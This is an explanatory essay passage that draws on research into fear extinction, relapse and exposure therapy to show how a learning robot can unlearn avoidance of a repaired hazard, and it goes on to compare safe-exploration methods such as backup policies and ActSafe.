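*The computational nature of memory modification* explains that classic error-correcting models of learning wrongly predict that extinction erases an animal's original lesson. A simple robot with one table entry per action does behave as those models predict. Once clear trips have raised its estimate for the corridor from 0 to 10, no trace of the slip remains, so the avoidance can't come back with time. But the robot has also lost a lesson it may need when the pipe leaks next winter.

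Renewal can occur when the robot computes its estimates from several features. Suppose a technician stands in the corridor during the robot's practice trips, and the robot's estimate is the sum of a weight for the corridor and a weight for the technician. The corridor's weight is 0 after the slip, and the technician's is 0 because the technician is new. Clear trips raise the total to 10, and training divides the rise equally, so each weight becomes 5. When the technician leaves, the estimate drops to 5, and the robot returns to the detour, which has an estimate of 6. If the technician had been absent from half of the practice trips, the only weights that fit every trip would have been 10 for the corridor and 0 for the technician.

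A builder could also recreate spontaneous recovery by accident. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes a version of the classic model in which an animal links safety to the place where extinction happened, and this link decays. An agent whose recent corrections faded faster than its old warnings would relapse in the same way. A language-model agent might too if it stores both "Tool A fails" and "Tool A works again" but retrieves only the first.

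### Designing exposure around surprise

Therapists used to keep patients in a feared situation until their fear went down. In *Maximizing Exposure Therapy* (2014), Craske, Treanor and colleagues recommend asking patients what they expect to happen and then contradicting that expectation as strongly as possible. A person who fears having a heart attack in a lift takes longer and longer rides, each just long enough to test the prediction, even if the fear stays high. Craske and colleagues also advise therapists to remove safety signals, practise in several places and use reminders of the exposure afterwards. They call this the inhibitory-learning approach because the new lesson has to suppress the old one.

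Some evidence supports the change. Krypotos and colleagues report that patients improved about equally whether their fear was high or low when exposure ended. Craske and colleagues cite a study in which continuing exposure to feared bodily sensations until patients put the chance of harm below 5% worked better than the standard method. Several of the other supporting studies come from their own group.

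Whether surprise itself makes exposure work is less certain. Jacoby (2016) described research on applying the theory to exposure as still in its "nascent stage". Pittig (2016), in *The key role of extinction learning in anxiety disorders*, called for replications and checks of long-term effects. Gromer, Hildebrandt and Stegmann (2023), in *The Role of Expectancy Violation in Extinction Learning*, still wrote that causal evidence "remains elusive". Treatment could be better, since about 30% of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder still have clinical-level symptoms after exposure, according to *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD*.

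Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues (2025) raise a more direct objection in *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*. In their account, a learner groups its experiences by the hidden situation that it thinks produced them. A very large surprise suggests a new situation, so the learner forms a separate "safe" memory and leaves the dangerous one unchanged, which can then return. A series of smaller surprises may be more likely to revise the old memory, which would make progress slower but relapse less likely. Berwian and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that needs testing before therapists act on it. It matters for an artificial agent only if the agent keeps separate estimates for different situations.

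Craske and colleagues also advise against reassuring patients before exposure, because a patient who expects less harm will be less surprised. That advice doesn't carry over to a simple value learner. If the robot's estimate is 0 and its learning rate is 0.2, one clear trip worth 10 raises the estimate to 2. If the builder first reassures the robot by setting its estimate to 6, the same trip produces a smaller prediction error but raises the estimate to 6.8. Reassurance could do harm only in an agent that stores what it has been told separately from what it has experienced.

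### A procedure for re-exposure

A robot may keep taking a detour around a broken pipe even when somebody believes the plumber has fixed it. Clinical research suggests a procedure for correcting this kind of avoidance. Prasad's experiments cover only part of that procedure, showing that a fading penalty on the safe route brought agents back to the route they had been avoiding.

1. Confirm the repair without sending the robot in. A person can inspect the pipe, or the robot can look at the floor from the entrance, much as the patient Susie watched the coffee shop from outside.
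2. Begin with trips on which a slip would do little harm, such as slow ones with a light load. Then raise the speed and the load to normal, or the robot may learn only that slow trips are safe.
3. Close the detour or penalise it, so that the robot actually enters the corridor.
4. Vary the lighting, the load, the time of day and the people present.
5. Withdraw the penalty gradually, along with any technician or extra sensor, and leave the robot's learning switched on.
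6. Test the robot again after a delay, in changed conditions, after a fresh slip, and in a corridor that really leaks.

Whether to close or penalise the detour depends on how the robot learns. The plain actor-critic robot in the loading bay had a preference of 9.8 for the ramp, and blocking the ramp barely changed it. A penalty would work better. If each trip up the ramp lost 10 extra points, the prediction errors would start at −10 and shrink by a tenth each time, adding up to −100. With a learning rate of 0.1, they would lower the preference by 10, enough to cancel it, and the robot would start staying in the bay well before then.

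A penalty has to be temporary, and even then it can leave the robot's estimate for the detour far too low (−0.7 in the earlier example). The builder can correct this by sending the robot along the detour ten times without the penalty, which brings the estimate back to 5.3.

The test with a fresh slip often shows that the treatment corrected the robot's estimate but not how it learns. With a learning rate of 0.2, any slip lowers the corridor's estimated value from 10 to 0 and sends the robot back to the detour. At an acceptable slip rate of 1%, a slip occurs after about 100 trips on average. Bouton recommends "booster" sessions for patients, and the robot would need them too unless the builder also lowered its learning rate.

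In experiments with food instead of shocks, Bouton's group found another way to protect against relapse. During extinction, they still gave animals food after one signal in eight. The animals' responses weakened less than with ordinary extinction, but came back more slowly when regular feeding resumed. The animals had apparently learned that one feeding doesn't mean more will follow. A robot that remembers recent trips might similarly learn that one slip doesn't mean more will follow, if its practice included an occasional harmless slip.

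Practising in several places also helps only up to a point. Rats that went through extinction in three chambers showed less renewal in a new one, but the benefit was smaller if they had also received shocks in three chambers. Bouton warns that even this method "might not be a magic bullet". Similarly, a robot that has slipped in many buildings will need to practise in many buildings.

The evaluator should score the final test with the earlier two-by-two table, so a treatment that makes the robot reckless doesn't look like a complete success.

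### When a test trip pays

Sometimes nobody can inspect the corridor, and the only way to find out is to send the robot in. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the corridor still causes a certain slip, and a 70% chance that it is dry. One trip is then worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5

on average. The detour would earn 6, so the test loses 11 points. If the floor turns out to be dry, the robot gains 4 points on every later trip. The average gain is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points per later trip, and 11 / 2.8 is 3.9, so the test pays for itself after about four more trips.

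| Chance that the hazard remains | Average loss from the test trip | Later trips needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 11 | 4 |
| 60% | 26 | 17 |
| 90% | 41 | 103 |

A robot with thousands of deliveries ahead should therefore test even a corridor that is probably still dangerous, as long as a slip does only this much harm.

The calculation assumes that one trip shows whether the corridor leaks. If a leak caused a slip on only half of trips, one clear trip would lower the chance of a leak only from 30% to 18%. The calculation also assumes that the robot acts on the result, but a robot whose estimate is 0 needs five clear trips before it prefers the corridor. If the first trip is clear, whoever runs the test should therefore keep the detour closed for four more. These extra trips lose nothing, because each one earns 10 on a dry floor.

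The first two steps of the procedure make the test much cheaper. Suppose a camera detects nine leaks out of ten and raises a false alarm on 5% of dry floors. If it sees no water, the chance of a leak falls from 30% to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 4.3%

and the trip is worth 7.8, which is already better than the detour. Without a camera, the robot could go slowly. If a slow trip earns 8 when clear and a slow slip loses only 4, the test is worth 4.4 on average and loses 1.6 points instead of 11.

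### Harm that no later trip can repay

When a slip would destroy the robot, the same calculation implies, disturbingly, that the builder should accept a 30% chance of losing it. With 10,000 deliveries left, a robot that always takes the detour will earn 60,000 points. If it tests the corridor, it has a 70% chance of earning 100,000 and a 30% chance of earning nothing, for an average of 70,000.

There are good reasons not to run the test. The points don't include the price of a new robot or the trouble caused to people waiting for parcels. The 30% chance of a leak is also only an estimate. If the real chance were 50%, the test would be worth 50,000 points on average, less than the detour, and the builder would discover the mistake only by losing the robot. When a slip loses only 40 points, the builder can correct a bad estimate on the next trip.

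If a slipping robot could hit a passer-by, the owner gets faster deliveries while the passer-by bears a risk they never agreed to. Adding up points for both hides this, and no number of later trips makes up for an injury. The sum should therefore include only recoverable harm to people who stand to gain or have accepted the risk. For any other harm, the builder needs evidence that doesn't require the robot to run the risk, or should accept the detour and lose 4 points a trip.

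### Other ways to correct the lesson

| Method | What it needs | Risk of a real accident during correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A simulator that includes the repair | None |
| Demonstration | Someone who can use the corridor, and whose experience applies to the robot | Falls on the demonstrator |
| Instruction | A reliable message and an agent that can use it | None until the agent acts on it |
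| Bonus for uncertainty | A measure of what the agent doesn't know | Present, unless combined with a safety limit |
| Partial reset | Knowledge of which part of the network holds the false lesson | Present, including from real hazards it has forgotten |
| Backup policy | A second controller that can rescue the agent in time | Reduced |
| Guaranteed safe exploration | A safe starting policy and a model that knows its own errors | Limited on average |

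Telling an agent that the hazard has gone works best if the agent plans ahead with a model of the world. Berwian and colleagues give the example of an employee who has worked out that admitting a small mistake won't lead to dismissal but still feels afraid and avoids telling the boss. The new belief hasn't changed the value learned from experience. They suggest imagining the conversation to update that value using the new belief. Similarly, a robot told that the pipe is fixed can update its model and run five simulated trips. These raise its estimate from 0 to 6.7 before it moves, but they will be wrong if the message is wrong.

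Demonstrations give an agent real evidence about what is dangerous or safe. Krypotos and colleagues note that people can learn to fear dogs by watching somebody else's fear. Similarly, a robot could learn that a corridor is safe from another robot's uneventful trips through it. The demonstrating robot has to be similar enough to the learner, because one with better tyres might cross a floor on which the learner would slip.

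A *bonus for uncertainty* gives an agent extra reward for going where it knows little. The simplest version is based on the number of visits, but this can leave a repair undiscovered. If the robot made 500 trips before its slip, the corridor counts as familiar, even though those trips provide no information about the floor today. A bonus that grows with the time since the last visit avoids this problem. If the bonus is half the square root of the number of trips since the last visit, a robot with an estimate of 0 will return after about 170 detours.

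Such bonuses can also lead an agent into real danger. In one of Prasad's lava grids, agents given a novelty bonus reached the goal in only 6% of attempts. Prasad attributes this to agents exploring into the lava, but also reports that deaths stayed near zero in all the comparison groups there.

Resetting a whole network erases true lessons along with false ones, and accidents rose when Mani and colleagues tried it. A builder could instead reset only the part that maintains the avoidance, which in the loading-bay robot is the actor. Setting the actor's preferences back to 0 would make the robot stay in the bay about half the time, up from once in 18,000 trials. If the pipe still leaked, the bay would flood on half of those stays, so at first the robot would get wet on about one trial in four. A reset can also fail if the replay buffer contains the slip but no clear trips since the repair,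 because training on that data will restore the false estimate.

### A backup policy that takes over near danger

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, gave an agent two policies. They first trained a safety policy in simulation, from many starting positions, until it could usually return the system to a stable state. Then they froze it and trained a second policy to reach goals. At every step, the program uses the worst 10% of predicted outcomes to estimate how well the safety policy could still rescue the agent. If the risk is too high, the safety policy takes over until the danger has passed.

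They tested this on a cart balancing a pole and on a simulated drone, where even doing nothing leads to a crash. The cart made at most 27 mistakes in any of its 12 training runs of 500,000 steps, and the drone made at most seven in any of its nine runs of a million steps. Some runs had none. The method has no formal guarantee, and its results depended heavily on the first stage. With one safety policy, the cart made no mistakes in any of its three runs, while with another it made more than 25 in its worst run.

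In the main cart experiment, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch had come too late. The critics disagreed strongly just before the failure that Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues show, which suggests that the safety policy had too little training in such states. Using that disagreement as an extra alarm might help.

The backup policy also produced new avoidance. The cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an ordinary learner. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues explain that the safety policy kept the cart away from goals near the ends of the track. The ordinary learner's results suggest that most of these goals were reachable. Stricter thresholds eliminated mistakes in every run, but the cart reached far fewer goals. Because the safety policy never changes during exploration, safe experience near the ends of the track cannot correct it.

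### Exploration with a guarantee

ActSafe, which As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, introduced, lets the agent's idea of what is safe grow as it learns. The agent builds a model of its world and keeps track of how uncertain each prediction is. While exploring, it chooses the policy that solves

maximise the uncertainty met along the way, subject to highest plausible expected harm ≤ d

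where d is the limit on harm. It is curious about what it doesn't know but assumes the worst about safety. Suppose the limit is 0.05 slips per trip and the robot can't rule out a 50% slip rate in the corridor. It may then use the corridor on one trip in ten. Once clear trips have brought the highest plausible rate down to 10%, it may use the corridor on every second trip.

As and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the expected harm stays within the limit in every episode. They also proved that the agent comes close to the best policy it can reach through such safe steps. The proof requires at least one safe policy to start from, a world that responds smoothly to small changes in action, and a model with reliable uncertainty estimates. A wet patch with a sharp edge would make the smoothness condition harder to meet. The guarantee limits only average harm, so the agent could still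 slip on any particular trip.

In two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, ActSafe caused no harm during ten episodes of exploration. A version that used its average prediction instead of its worst-case one broke the safety limits, as did an agent that sought only uncertainty. But ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward.

In tasks with camera images, ActSafe started with a randomly initialized network that could not yet predict what was safe, so the agent first had to collect data for 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total, during which harm didn't count. After that, ActSafe broke the limits much less often than the other methods. In three harder tasks that rewarded only reaching the goal, it did far better than an agent that pursued reward alone, and it exceeded the limit only once.

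A builder who can't allow a harmful warm-up has to get those first 200,000 steps from a simulator or a supervised setting. As with other cost limits, a limit of zero would keep the robot out of the corridor until evidence comes from elsewhere.
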